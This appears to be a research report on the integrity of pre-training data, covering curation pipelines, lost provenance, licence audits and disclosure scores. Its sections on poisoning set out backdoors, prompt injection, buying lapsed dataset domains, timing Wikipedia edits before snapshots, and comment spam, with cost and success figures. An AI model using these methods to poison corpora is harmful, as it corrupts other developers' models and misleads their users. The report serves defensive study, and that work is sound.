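# Integrity risks in AI pre-training data: missing provenance, poisoning and the spread of upstream faults

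## What does integrity mean for pre-training data?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers build it by running trillions of words through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. This first and longest phase of training is pre-training, and the large, mixed body of data used for it is the pre-training corpus. Most of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish and nobody vouches for all of it. A fault in the corpus can become a fault in the model, and it can spread further because other developers build on finished corpora and models. Research on the integrity of training data covers how such faults get in, whether anyone can notice them, and what a developer can do about them.

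### From a web page to a model

Suppose a local history society publishes a web page that says an iron bridge opened in 1847. A series of automatic steps determines whether that sentence ever reaches a model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such series in unusual detail. The team, most of whose core members work at the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, released the data, the code, and both the intermediate and finished models.

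First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, has to visit the page. Many developers leave this to Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 of its releases, running to the end of 2024. Each document is one saved copy of one page, so the bridge page may appear several times.

The saved copy is HTML, the code a browser uses to display the page. An extraction program keeps what it classifies as the main text and removes the menus, banners and markup. This step also loses some of the information a reader would use to judge the page. *CORTEX* (2026), which proposes a pipeline that extracts metadata such as the publication date, includes a comparison showing that the pipelines behind four well-known web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) do not.

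Ettinger and colleagues next apply rules of thumb to discard pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages with stock spam phrases or no English text. These rules removed 84.6% of the documents. They test only a page's address and the form of its text, so they would not detect the error if the bridge had really opened in 1874.

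The next step removes duplicates. One pass computes a hash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, and keeps one document per fingerprint. This pass alone cut the collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Another pass finds near-copies, such as an article that several sites carry under different headers, and keeps the copy with the latest crawl date, which may not be the original. A last pass deletes passages within documents that are 500 bytes or longer (roughly 80 words) and also occur elsewhere, leaving at least one occurrence. This left 9.7 billion documents, under 4% of what the crawls had held. Developers call text extraction, filtering and duplicate removal together the curation pipeline.

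To blend the remaining data, Ettinger and colleagues used one classifier to sort the pages into 24 topics and another to score each page's quality. They trained many very small models on different proportions of sources and topics to see which worked best. They also dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best-scoring ones up to seven times. The final mix has about 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and the rest from academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedias.

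Finally, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The bridge page is now a few hundred integers in a stream of trillions. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token at each position, and the training program adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, using the same calculation whether the society or a forger wrote the sentence.

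Other open pipelines look much like this one. *FLUX* (2026), which also proposes a better pipeline, describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous in their core design. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a different model, lists the same main steps for crawls up to October 2025, plus a block on known malicious domains and a classifier for sensitive content. But Ettinger and colleagues point out that many developers release a model's weights and not its training data. Outsiders can therefore mostly only guess how far the closed pipelines differ.

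After pre-training the model goes through several more stages:

- **Mid-training.** Developers continue the same next-token training on a smaller and choicer set. For Olmo 3 this came to 100 billion tokens, more than half of them from sources labelled synthetic, which mostly means that other models wrote or rewrote the text. High-scoring pages from the web crawl return here too. A short further stretch on long documents follows.
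- **Supervised fine-tuning.** Developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it answers a question where it might otherwise have continued it with more questions.
- **Preference training.** The data are pairs of answers to one prompt, a better and a worse, and training makes answers of the better kind more likely.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model produces its own answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training raises the probability of whatever scored well.
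- **Deployment.** People and other software send prompts to the finished model. Its weights stay as they are unless somebody trains it again.

Post-training usually means supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It is not sharply separated from the earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, deliberately put some instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data.

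### Integrity and its neighbours

Security engineers mostly define integrity for data that has an owner. In its public glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *data integrity* narrowly, to mean that nobody has altered the data without authorisation during storage, processing or transit. A second entry, *DI*, also covers accidental change and loss.

"Unauthorised" is hard to apply to the web. Anyone who comments under the bridge page through the society's own form has permission to do so. If the comment is one of ten thousand that a single operator has posted to push a product, nobody has broken into anything, so the data keeps its integrity under the narrow definition. Yet the developer who collects the comment mistakes it for ordinary talk among readers. A broader definition suits training data better: data has integrity when it is what its users take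 it to be, and when nothing has altered it, by design or by accident, in ways they do not know of. The definition covers only unknown changes because a curation pipeline alters almost every page, and a change that the developer knows of and has documented is not a fault.

A drawback of this definition is that it depends on expectations. Users of a corpus labelled as a crawl of the public web should expect rumour and error in it. The same pages would lack integrity if they were labelled as vetted history.

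People most often confuse integrity with quality. Suppose the society's historian misread a ledger and wrote 1874 in good faith. If every later copy is faithful and readers know the page is the work of an amateur society, the page has integrity even though the date is wrong. A note in a 2007 standard for industrial control systems, reproduced in IADC Lexicon's *Data Integrity* entry, likewise limits the term to the constancy of data values, excluding what the values represent and whether their source deserves trust. A curation pipeline's quality scores would not catch the error either. Ettinger and colleagues trained their classifier to prefer text that resembles chatbot instructions, conversations and plain-language explanations over ordinary web text, and fluent text that contains a mistake may well resemble these.

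If the historian gets the year right, but someone with access to the stored corpus changes 1847 to 1874 after the crawl, the data has clearly lost integrity. The altered sentence reads as well as the original, so its quality score hardly changes. Checking the page on the society's website wouldn't expose the error, because the year there is still correct. Only comparing the stored copy with an earlier one could reveal the change.

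Authenticity concerns who made the data. Suppose the bridge's owner publishes a statement that engineers inspected the bridge last spring, and attaches a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key vouched for exactly this data. If no inspection took place, the statement is a lie, but it is still authentic and unaltered, and the signature remains valid. According to one security glossary's entry on *data integrity service*, authenticity depends on integrity, because nobody can verify where data came from if it has changed on the way. But data can have integrity without authenticity, as when an anonymous page that makes no claim about its author reaches the corpus intact. A forged page is harder to classify, because its text may be unaltered since the forgery while readers still take it for someone else's. It lacks integrity on the broader definition, and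 a US statutory wording that NIST lists also counts authenticity as part of integrity.

Lawfulness is also a separate question, because a licence determines who may copy a text, not whether the text is true. An openly licensed page can be false or planted, and a pirated textbook can be accurate and complete. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) therefore needed two steps. It gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, then filtered it by language and, for web pages, by quality before training on it.

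### Records, and what their absence hides

Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, when, and under what rights. Lineage is the part of provenance that records each step in which the data was copied, changed or combined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls for extending the record beyond the data itself, into an auditable chain from the source through a model's inferences to the actions based on them, with a minimum set of fields at every stage.

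A corpus can have good lineage but poor provenance. Ettinger and colleagues published their tools and the data at several stages, so an outsider can follow a document from their cleaned pool into the training mix, although the published mix is a reconstruction of what the training runs sampled. But this chain begins at the crawl, so it can't establish who wrote the bridge page or whether the crawler saved the text the society had written.

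Suppose the corpus has 1874 where the society wrote 1847. A vandal may have edited the page shortly before the crawler copied it, or an employee of the developer may have changed the stored file. Either would be deliberate manipulation. It is just as possible that the change was an accidental error. Ettinger and colleagues extracted part of their corpus from academic PDFs with text-recognition software, which can swap two digits. Removing duplicates can also cause accidental errors. If a site prints the same long note under every story, saying that the stories are invented, the pass that deletes repeated passages could strip the note from most of them, so that they appear in the corpus as fact even though their author had labelled them as fiction.

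A wrong year in the finished corpus could come from manipulation or a software error, and the corpus alone does not show which. Telling them apart requires a dated copy of the original page, a fingerprint of the file at each step, or a log of who handled it. Losing that record is a fault in its own right, even though it leaves the text unchanged. Without it, a developer cannot tell whether to look for other tampering by the same person or to fix the program and run it again.

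### What poisoners want and what they control

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes it from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the weights directly, for instance by offering a doctored model for others to build on. The taxonomy uses "integrity violation" to mean that an attacker has forced a system to work against its intended purpose. That term describes how a model behaves, whereas integrity in this report describes the data, and a corpus can lack it without any visible effect on a model.

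Poisoners may have different goals. One is to plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a small square of white pixels in a picture. Vassilev and colleagues observe that this attack requires control over both the training data and the input to the finished model. With a public chatbot, the attacker can type the trigger. If the trigger is a phrase that people already use, unwitting users will supply it.

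Belief manipulation uses no trigger, because the poisoner wants the model to favour a chosen claim or product whoever asks and however they phrase the question. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with propaganda on social media. The poisoner aims to reach people through the future model.

An attack that makes the model worse in general is sabotage, but in practice the categories overlap. Graf and colleagues class it as an attack on model quality when a model answers certain phrases with nonsense, so that nobody can get help on those topics. This is sabotage carried out through a backdoor. The backdoor mechanism matters more than the purpose to anyone testing the model, because a backdoor has no effect in tests that lack the trigger, while general damage should lower ordinary test scores.

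Attackers differ at least as much in what they can reach. The weakest control one page, or only a comment on someone else's, and have almost no control over what happens to their text after they post it. Graf and colleagues set out three conditions that planted text has to meet: the page must accept it, the crawler and the extraction program must preserve it, and the curation pipeline must let it through. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three probabilities, each conditional on the text having passed the previous stage. Site owners control the first stage, and crawler operators and developers control the other two. Outsiders can still test their text against some of the filters, because developers have published them and anyone can run them.

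An attacker who can write to many pages has the same chance of success on each page but a better chance overall. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses for others to download, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how someone can buy a lapsed address on the list and put new content there. This buyer's position is between that of an outsider and an insider. The strongest position is control over the dataset itself, which an employee, an intruder or a supplier might have. Anyone who can edit the corpus after curation can choose exactly which documents to change, without waiting for a crawler or getting past a filter.

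Prompt injection is often discussed alongside poisoning, but it attacks a model in use. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to the way a language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so that text a user only wanted summarised can work as a command. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the model will read while carrying out a task. A single hostile paragraph can therefore serve both attacks. If an assistant opens the page and obeys the paragraph, that is prompt injection, and the influence ordinarily ends once the paragraph is no longer part of the model's input. If a crawler saves the page and a developer trains a model on it, that is poisoning, and the effect remains in the model's weights after the site's owner has deleted the paragraph.

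## Why do large corpora lack records of where their contents came from?

When a crawler visits the history society's page about its iron bridge, it leaves a fairly good record. Common Crawl saves the raw data, including the crawler's request and the server's response, in a format called WARC. It also keeps an index that gives the page address and time of each capture. According to Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index*, each entry also includes the status code the server returned, the type and language of the content, the name of the archive file, the position and length of the record within that file, and a digest, which is a SHA-1 hash of the contents. With the file name, position and length, anyone can fetch the original capture and check it against the digest.

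The entry does not record who wrote the page or whether the society had the right to publish it. But it leads to a dated copy of the page, which would show whether a wrong year in the finished corpus was already on the website. To use the entry, a developer needs some link back to it from the text in the corpus, and that link can be lost at any later step.

### From the capture to the token stream

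Common Crawl also publishes the plain text of each page in files called WET. These refer back to the original request, so text can be extracted without losing that link. But the pipelines behind Olmo 3 and *CORTEX* start from the raw HTML and run their own extraction programs.

An author's name, publication date or licence notice often sits in a web page's markup or footer, and is usually lost when a program extracts the main text. *CORTEX* also ran Trafilatura over its pages because it found that its main extractor, Resiliparse, does not reliably recover structured metadata such as the publication date.

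The address is easier to keep because the archive already has it in a separate field, but it also disappears when a developer reduces a corpus to plain text. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of language models trained with metadata attached to the text, points out that an address reveals the country, region and news outlet. Keeping such information during pre-training gave a modest but consistent benefit on news text at the scales tested. Even a developer who cares only about performance therefore has some reason to keep addresses, though probably not a strong one.

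Removing duplicates can also erase the record of where else a text appeared. Suppose the society copied its text from a newspaper, and forty other sites did the same. The pipeline keeps one version and its address. *CORTEX* keeps the earliest occurrence within a single crawl, while Olmo 3's pass for near-copies kept the latest. Neither rule reliably keeps the newspaper's version, because a crawler may reach it before or after the copies. Unless the developer logs the discarded addresses, nobody can later tell that there were forty-one copies. That can matter, because identical text on forty sites in one week may be the best sign that a single operator posted it. But the log would be long, since Olmo 3's first pass alone removed about 26 billion documents, twice as many as it kept.

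Many developers then build on corpora that somebody else has finished. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run, designed for outsiders to audit, that combined two web corpora and a code collection. The team relied on the three suppliers' filtering and removed no further duplicates, so the bridge page could arrive from two suppliers. Readers can still identify which releases to check. *IndustryLLM* (2026), on a model for industrial purchasing, describes a corpus of about 100 billion tokens, some 60 billion of them from general-purpose corpora. It lists the names and versions of those general corpora among the details that are unavailable, so a reader trying to trace a sentence from them could not identify even the release it came from.

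Repackaging can also change the stated rights. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe datasets that are compiled several times, until their original sources are lost or little known. Some licences have a share-alike clause, which requires copies and adaptations to keep the same terms. People who merge many datasets often face conflicting clauses of this kind, and Mahari and colleagues report that these people frequently replace the clauses with stricter or looser terms.

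Machine rewriting makes the source even harder to trace because it changes the words themselves. If a developer has a language model turn the bridge page into a quiz question, the new text has an unrelated hash, and a search for the society's sentences finds nothing. An extra field with the original's identifier would preserve the link, but the metadata for *IndustryLLM* give only aggregate estimates for such transformed text. They do not separate one rewriting procedure from another, or show whether a transformed record replaces its source or is kept alongside it. If it replaces the source, and the rewriting model wrote 1874 instead of 1847, the corpus no longer contains the correct year for comparison.

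Finally, the training software joins the documents into one stream of tokens, with a marker between documents, and cuts the stream into pieces of equal length. In *OPEN-1B* each piece was 4,096 tokens long, so a single piece could hold the end of the bridge page and the start of a recipe, with neither page's address recorded in the tokens.

The order of documents can sometimes be recovered after shuffling. The *OPEN-1B* team made the order depend only on the seed, the number that starts the shuffling program, so anyone with the same files, code and seed can work out which document stood at which point in training. The record is destroyed only if the developer loses one of those three things, but outsiders can't recover it if the developer keeps any of them private.

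### Audits of published datasets

Most figures on missing records come from audits of licences. Licences reveal little about tampering, but auditors can count them.

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced 44 widely used collections of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. They compiled the licence information reported in papers, in the collections themselves, and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, which host or list datasets. They then searched for a licence that the creators had given specifically to the data, because a licence in a code repository may cover only the code. Where a dataset had several licences, they classed it by the strictest.

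The three sites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The audit reduced that share to about 31%, so more than half of the datasets with no listed licence did have one that the sites had omitted. For the rest, it is hard to tell whether the creators meant to release the data without terms or forgot to include them.

Mahari and colleagues also report that GitHub described licences too permissively in 29% of cases, Hugging Face in 27% and Papers with Code in 16%. These rates include missing licences as well as false labels, since the counts behind them add up only if a missing licence ranks as more permissive than a non-commercial one. On Hugging Face, the 27% comes to 505 datasets. For 217 of these, the site gave no licence and the auditors found a restrictive one. For another 164, the site showed a licence that allows commercial use and the auditors found none for the data. The clearest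 errors are the 122 datasets, under 7% of all the datasets, that the site labelled as open to commercial use although their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic purposes. Mahari and colleagues trace the errors largely to contributors who mistook a licence on code for a licence on data.

The group also tried to trace the texts to their original sources. Researchers mostly describe their sources in the prose of their papers, so volunteers had to go through about 500 papers by hand. Even so, the makers of 7% of the datasets had used web pages that they did not disclose.

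The initiative later extended its audits to speech and video. According to Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, its work shows that many datasets lack explicit licence documentation and that permissive labels can contradict the underlying sources. They also audited whether the documents behind a label exist and are passed on with the data.

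Jewitt and colleagues examined the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 136,890 (7.1%) listed a training dataset in the field meant for it, while 29.6% listed the model they were built on. The dataset figure is low partly because of what people upload, as more than nine in ten models had not received a single "like" from another user. The researchers then took the models with at least one like and added their ancestors, the models they were directly or indirectly built on. They could connect 39,942 of the resulting 152,246 models (about 26%) to a dataset, including cases where only an ancestor listed one. They could not match 2,321 of 12,514 dataset references to anything on the site. A listed dataset may also be only the last one used, with the pre-training corpus left out.

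The audit then covered only complete chains that run from a dataset through a model to software on GitHub. Of the 3,338 datasets in these chains, 3,222 (96.5%) had no licence file. A dataset without this file can still have a licence, because Hugging Face has uploaders state the licence as a label in the README, the dataset's descriptive page. A separate check covered the 1,015 datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, all of which require anyone who passes the data on to include the licence text. Only 36 of them (3.5%) contained the full text, and 23 of those 36 also had a notice naming the copyright holder.

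Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often such notices survive. They followed 58 links from the few datasets with complete documents to models trained on them, and 16 of the models still had the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from models to applications, 121 kept the model's notice. The matching program looked for the literal words, so it may have missed reformatted notices. Still, the losses are large, and they occurred even where the first step in the chain was fully documented.

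Mahari and colleagues studied fine-tuning sets that anyone could download. Jewitt and colleagues studied public uploads, and warn against extrapolating from the "traceable slice", their term for the minority of models whose makers name their data. Neither audit examined the pre-training corpora of closed laboratories, so neither shows whether OpenAI or Google keeps a full internal log of every document or almost no log at all.

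### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they tell the public, using 100 indicators. Twenty of these concern training data, with twelve on how the company acquired it, three on how it processed it, and five on properties such as size and language. The average total score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven, which includes Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36.

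Wan and colleagues list training data among the topics on which companies disclose least. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls the whole industry "systemically opaque" about training data. This third edition of the index was still current in October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

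The average had been 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from stricter criteria, since Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), explains that the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. The 2024 and 2025 scores are therefore not fully comparable, and the evidence for a low level in 2025 is stronger than the evidence for the size of the drop.

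Even a high score would not amount to provenance. For public datasets, for example, Wan and colleagues ask for the five largest sources by volume. A company could answer accurately without letting anyone check whether the bridge page is in the corpus. Two of the data indicators are stricter, covering whether a third party has direct access to the data and whether the description is detailed enough for outsiders to replicate the data.

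Releasing a model's weights does little to fill the gap. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues describe as three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition requires.

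### Corpora that keep more of the record

Some developers have kept much better records, including the Olmo 3 team for its corpus, Dolma 3. FineWeb, a large web corpus that Hugging Face released in 2024, stores each text with its URL, the crawl date and the path of the archive file it came from. A reader can use these to find the original capture in Common Crawl and check the extracted text against the HTML. But the crawl date may be years after the page was published, and the author's name is missing unless it appears in the text.

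Corpora built from licensed or public-domain material can keep fuller records, because their makers have to examine rights before they collect anything. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses the Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens with well-documented licensing and authorship metadata. The researchers parsed a sample of it into grammatical structures and removed duplicates, and they kept the metadata through both steps. Records can survive such heavy processing if the software is designed to preserve them. The researchers could therefore break down their training text by licence and by source collection, of which the parsed corpus had 47.

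Provenance records also help people who build later corpora. *The Common Pile v0.1* used the Data Provenance Initiative's annotations to select a small part of its data. The annotations made it possible to filter for datasets that were in English or code, were not generated by a model, had an open licence according to the audit, and had only original sources recognised as public domain. Without these hand-made annotations, someone would have had to read the papers again to make the selection.

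*Manacá-1B* (2026) describes an explicit decision to trade scale for provenance in a Brazilian Portuguese model. Its corpus has about 20 billion tokens from three openly licensed sources, and the source, a language tag and a quality score are stored with the data. Olmo 3 trained on nearly 300 times as much text. The Common Corpus, at about a third of the size of Olmo 3's mix, shows that keeping provenance requires giving up less scale than this comparison suggests. However, a developer who wants everything on the web cannot have an author and a licence for all of it.

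### Why developers do not document their data

Mahari and colleagues give two disincentives: the effort that attribution takes at modern scale and the growing scrutiny over copyright. Effort is a fair explanation for missing authors and licences, but a poor one for missing addresses. Storing a typical web address, a date and a digest takes about 200 bytes per document. For the 9.7 billion documents left after duplicate removal for Olmo 3, that would take about 2 terabytes, which is small compared with the text itself. Authorship and rights take more effort to record because somebody has to interpret them. Legal experts and volunteers did this for 1,858 datasets, but nobody could repeat that procedure for billions of pages.

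A coarser public summary takes even less work. European Union law now requires developers of general-purpose models to publish one, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed five in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those for the Swiss model Apertus and Hugging Face's SmolLM, while Microsoft's for its Phi model failed. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that well-funded companies can hardly claim that the work is too much for them when small teams have done it. As of March 2026, they had found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

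Legal exposure seems to me the more serious deterrent, at least for companies that have used material without permission.

Rightsholders can use a list of sources to work out whom to sue and for what, and the sums can be large. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case over training data, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Jewitt and colleagues argue that records can also protect developers. In the United States, a developer who relies on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, has to prove the defence, at great expense and with an uncertain outcome, whereas a developer with complete licence documents can point to permission. Both arguments can be right, because that protection depends on the data being properly licensed. Developers who use unlicensed data therefore have the least reason to keep records.

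The case for trade secrecy is stronger than critics sometimes allow. Blankvoort and colleagues say that developers became more secretive as competition grew, both to gain an advantage and to avoid liability. A rival that knew the final proportions of a data mix could skip the trial runs needed to find them, such as those the Olmo 3 team made. But a company could publish its sources while withholding its proportions and filter settings. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, as do the next two highest scorers, Writer and AI21 Labs. Their customers may ask more questions about data than users of consumer chatbots do, in which case IBM's example would not carry over easily to OpenAI.

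Another argument against disclosure is that it helps attackers. This has some merit, since attackers can buy lapsed web addresses and test planted text against published filters, but the risk depends on the form of disclosure. A list of addresses is dangerous if others will download the pages afresh, because the content can change after the list is published. A frozen copy of the text avoids this problem, but it still shows attackers what kind of page passed the filters last time. A confidential record that only an auditor sees doesn't help attackers unless it leaks.

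Secrecy is also weak protection for a corpus built from the public web. Attackers know that many developers use Common Crawl, and they can practise on open pipelines even if a developer keeps its own secret. Secrecy makes planted pages harder to catch, because it keeps out people who might notice them, such as a local historian who knows when a bridge really opened.

Trade secrecy and security are at most reasons not to publish a record, and a developer can still keep a complete one in-house. Of the three motives, only legal exposure could lead a developer not to keep a record at all, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal files. Without a record, even the developer's own engineers cannot trace a poisoned document.

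## How can an outsider get text into a training corpus?

Suppose someone wants future models to give a false date, 1874, for the opening of the history society's bridge. They have no access to any developer's files, so they need a developer to collect the date. They could change what a listed web address returns, edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy, post comments on other people's pages, or publish so much that the developer collects some of it.

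### Changing what a listed address returns

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and contain no images. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses, each with a caption taken from the page where the image appeared. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the makers from distributing the images, so people who train on the dataset download the images themselves and may do so years after the makers compiled the list.

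In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what can happen when someone buys lapsed addresses on such lists. They call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compile the list and the people who download from it see different content at the same address. If the society let its domain lapse, the buyer could replace its photograph of the bridge with another picture. The caption would stay the same, since it is part of the published list. The buyer wouldn't need to know who will download the dataset, or when.

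Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets to find out how many were for sale. They did this in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, then checked whether a registrar was offering it. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or in COYO-700M, a similar dataset (about 75,000), for no more than $60 a year.

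Older lists tend to be more exposed. In PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. New lists can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. Each month they counted at least 10 downloads of LAION-400M and at least 29 of CC-3M, a smaller captioned set. Over the study, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. To test the effect on a model, they altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. When they replaced 1,000 images per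 target and left the captions unchanged, the model mislabeled the chosen image for 60% of the targets.

The researchers also looked for domains that had changed hands and now returned different images, which could be a sign that someone had already tried this. In CC-3M they found one such domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M they could inspect only a sample of the domains with changed images, and none in the sample looked malicious.

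Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now offer a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download program has an option to check it. The check stops the attack, but it also rejects images that an honest owner has only resized, which may lead many users to leave it off. Three more datasets of this kind were released without hashes after Carlini and colleagues first published their findings.

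Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed because the archive distributes the pages as it saved them. Someone could still buy a lapsed domain and fill it with new text, but as with any other site, the text would enter the corpus only if a later crawl captured the page and the filters kept it.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping its pages and offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia instead. If an attacker changed the year in a Wikipedia article about the bridge, an editor might well change it back within minutes. But if the snapshot program copies the article before the correction, the false year stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

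The attacker has to know when the snapshot program will reach the article. At the time of the study, snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, which runs the site, published live progress figures. Carlini and colleagues could therefore use one snapshot to estimate when the next would reach a given article, mostly to within half an hour. They allowed another half hour for uncertainty about the previous snapshot, and concluded that an attacker could on average make an edit within the hour before the article was copied. In their data, about 32% of corrections came more than an hour after the edit.

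An edit has to be made before the snapshot, but making it too early gives editors time to remove it. For each article, Carlini and colleagues multiplied the chance that an edit would be in time by the chance that nobody would have reverted it yet. They averaged the result over all articles and chose the timing that gave the highest average. With that timing, they estimated that edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles would end up in the snapshot.

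Nobody is likely to poison that much, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts and IP addresses. For someone targeting a single article, the figure means roughly one chance in fifteen per snapshot. That assumes a single attempt, and repeated attempts would improve the odds. Carlini and colleagues based the estimate on past edits alone and made none of their own.

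Smaller Wikipedias are often easier targets. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 were more exposed than English. A small encyclopaedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing of the copy easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues found that it supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

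Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikimedia copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run. They estimate that this would protect 89.5% of articles if the run took 24 hours. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime, which should catch about 90% of the vandalism. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but the only defences that Carlini and colleagues report as adopted are the image hashes.

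### Commenting on other people's pages

Frontrunning and split-view poisoning both depend on knowing in advance what a dataset will include. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who doesn't know this and uses a program to post comments on many ordinary sites. Their method, HALFLIFE, quantifies each of the three conditions that planted text must meet. They applied it to a Common Crawl release from December 2025 and the published filters of Olmo 3.

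| What has to happen | How Graf and colleagues estimated it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The page accepts comments | They searched 181,857 pages for comment software | 0.034 |
| The comment reaches the extracted text | They put test comments into saved pages and ran an extraction program | 0.719 |
| The page passes the filters | They ran Olmo 3's filters on the extracted text | 0.055 |

The test comments were short questions with answers, averaging 37.5 words, and they replaced comments already in the saved pages. The filter figure is the product of three pass rates: 28.8% of the pages that reached the filters passed the rules of thumb, 40.4% of those passed the language check, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier.

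Multiplying the three probabilities gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference. An attacker who wants *n* documents in the corpus needs about *n* divided by this probability in attempts. For 250 documents, the number that earlier research found sufficient to plant a backdoor, that is roughly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues use a range of 100,000 to a million and consider it feasible with automated commenting.

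An "attempt" in this calculation can be any page in the crawl, including the 96.6% that show no comments. Counting only posted comments, about 6,300 would be enough (250 divided by 0.719 × 0.055). Posting them might be harder than the estimate implies, because in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. If those pages pass the later stages at the same rate as other pages with comments, an attacker limited to them would have to go through about 820,000 pages of the crawl to place 250 documents.

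Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's corpus. The 0.13% figure is a fair measure of how much of the web is open to outsiders' text, but it overstates how much one operator could add. To reach it, the operator would have to comment on every page that allows comments, which means tens of millions of pages in a single crawl.

Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly increase survival. The kind of message mattered more when they had another model paraphrase the pages, as some developers do to improve web text. A claim that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3% of the paraphrased documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. Paraphrasing web pages would therefore remove most crude sabotage,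 such as random characters, but leave much of the propaganda.

Buying advertisements does not get text into a crawler's saved pages, though it looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of sites. Ad networks choose most advertisements in an automatic auction that starts when a browser runs the page's scripts. Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts, so the copy has an empty slot where a visitor would see an advertisement. Graf and colleagues found more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, and none contained a text advertisement.

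The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most ad slots now filled, usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. A few slots contained readable text, which was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code. The study did not cover sponsored articles. Publishers place these in the page itself, so the obstacles that keep auctioned advertisements out of a corpus would not apply to them.

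The 0.13% figure for comments is best treated as a rough estimate for one open pipeline. Graf and colleagues posted real comments only on their own test sites, to avoid harming anyone. Their simulation on public pages assumes the comment is already in place, so it leaves out spam filters and moderators who might delete it before a crawler arrives. Including them would lower the figure. The simulation used one pipeline's data filters, and another developer's could be stricter or looser. Closed laboratories may also run crawlers that visit different pages.

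### Mass publication and the Pravda network

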